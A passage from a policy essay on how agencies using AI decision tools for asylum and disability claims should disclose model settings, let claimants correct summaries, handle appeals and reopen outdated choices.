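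| Training target | Which decisions or expert labels the model learned from, from which years, and how much weight each adjudicator received |
| Decision threshold | Recommends a grant at 20% or above, which treats a wrong denial as four times as bad as a wrong grant |
| Audit results | Grant rates and disagreement on close files, with and without the tool, for each open question and model version |

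Agencies may worry that applicants will exploit this information. Laqueur and Copus note that people might change the facts they present to get a better score, and that people with weak cases might come forward because they expect a favourable score. Both risks are real if a formula uses a few inputs that are easy to fake. But lawyers already study published precedents and look for the evidence that wins. If applicants learn that a medical report helps and go to a doctor, the agency gets better evidence. The agency can publish the policy and still keep its fraud checks and test files secret.

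### What a claimant should receive, and how to appeal

Before the interview or hearing, the agency should tell the claimant in plain language which tool it will use and for what. Afterwards it should send them any summary of their evidence, in a language they can read, and give them time to correct it before anyone decides the claim. This would take some of the time that the tool saves. The agency could make corrections faster by linking each statement in the summary to the transcript, which would also help caseworkers check it.

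The claimant should receive the decision along with the model version and everything the tool showed the adjudicator, including any score or flag. In the reasons for the decision, the adjudicator should address any correction the claimant made. For example, the adjudicator might explain that they accepted that two dates came from different calendars and relied on something else.

An appeal body can't review the model's output unless it is in the case file. How the body should treat that output depends on the kind of appeal. If a judge hears the claim afresh, the simplest protection is to have the judge read the evidence without seeing the output. If the appeal body defers to the first decision, it needs to compare the output with the evidence. Otherwise it may uphold a well-written refusal that repeats a mistake from the model's summary.

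The hardest issue on appeal is whether an error in the model's output affected the decision. The claimant can't prove how the caseworker reached it, and running the model again with the corrected fact would only show whether the model's answer changes. It would be fairer to put the burden of proof on the agency. If the output contained a serious error on a disputed point, the decision should stand only if the agency can show that it rests on other grounds. Otherwise, a different adjudicator who hasn't seen the output should decide the claim again.

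Individual appeals are a poor way to challenge the policy behind a tool. One refused applicant can show that a summary omitted an explanation, but not that the tool omits explanations in a third of cases, or that its threshold is too high. Lawyers and advocacy groups need the audit results to show either of those. They also need a procedure for asking the agency to change a setting that affects everyone.

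### When to reopen a choice

The grid also shows how a public choice can stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. Disability decisions still rely on job data that the Labor Department developed in 1938 and last updated in 1991. An adjudicator could deny a claim on the grounds that the claimant could work as a telegrapher. Government Executive (2025) reports that the agency stopped using 114 such occupations to deny claims only in 2024. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of the replacement data at more than $300 million over more than a decade, and the agency still hasn't fully put them into use.

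The policy has also been hard to revise, and the important age thresholds are still 50 and 55. The Social Security Administration proposed new age categories in *Age as a Factor in Evaluating Disability* (2005). It later asked the public how age, education, and work experience should count in *Vocational Factors of Age, Education, and Work Experience*, citing changes in technology and the workforce since 1978.

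Expiry dates could prevent some of this, but they carry risks. If the grid had lapsed in 1988 and nobody had agreed on a replacement, claimants would have gone back to inconsistent vocational experts. People who disliked the policy could have ended it by delaying a replacement. It makes more sense for a tool's factual information to expire sooner than its policy rules. Information about conditions in a country might lapse after six months, while the rule about corrected dates would stay in force until the agency reviewed it, perhaps every three years.

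Some events should reopen a choice immediately, such as a court ruling on the question, a new law, or an audit showing that an update has changed how the model weighs a fact. A model trained on immigration decisions from 1984 would have learned the stricter test of persecution that the Supreme Court rejected in 1987. After such a ruling, the agency should rerun the tool's test files on the affected question and switch off its advice on that question until the results follow the new law.

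A slower danger is that no such ruling ever comes. If every adjudicator follows the same tool, the disagreement that prompts higher courts to step in may disappear before any of them has considered which answer is right. Retraining the tool on those decisions would make its original answer look like settled law. An agency can reduce this risk by labelling decisions made with the tool and leaving them out of the training data. It can also ask an appeal body for a published ruling on questions that still divide adjudicators working without the tool.

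When the answer to an open question changes, some people will already have lost their claims under the old one. To find them, the agency must have recorded which version of the tool and which instructions it used for each claim, and which open questions the claim raised. Suppose a court rules that an ordinary family can be a "particular social group" after a year in which the agency's tool gave the opposite advice. If 300 of that year's 4,000 refusals depended on this point, the agency can offer those 300 people a new decision, although it may already have deported some of them.
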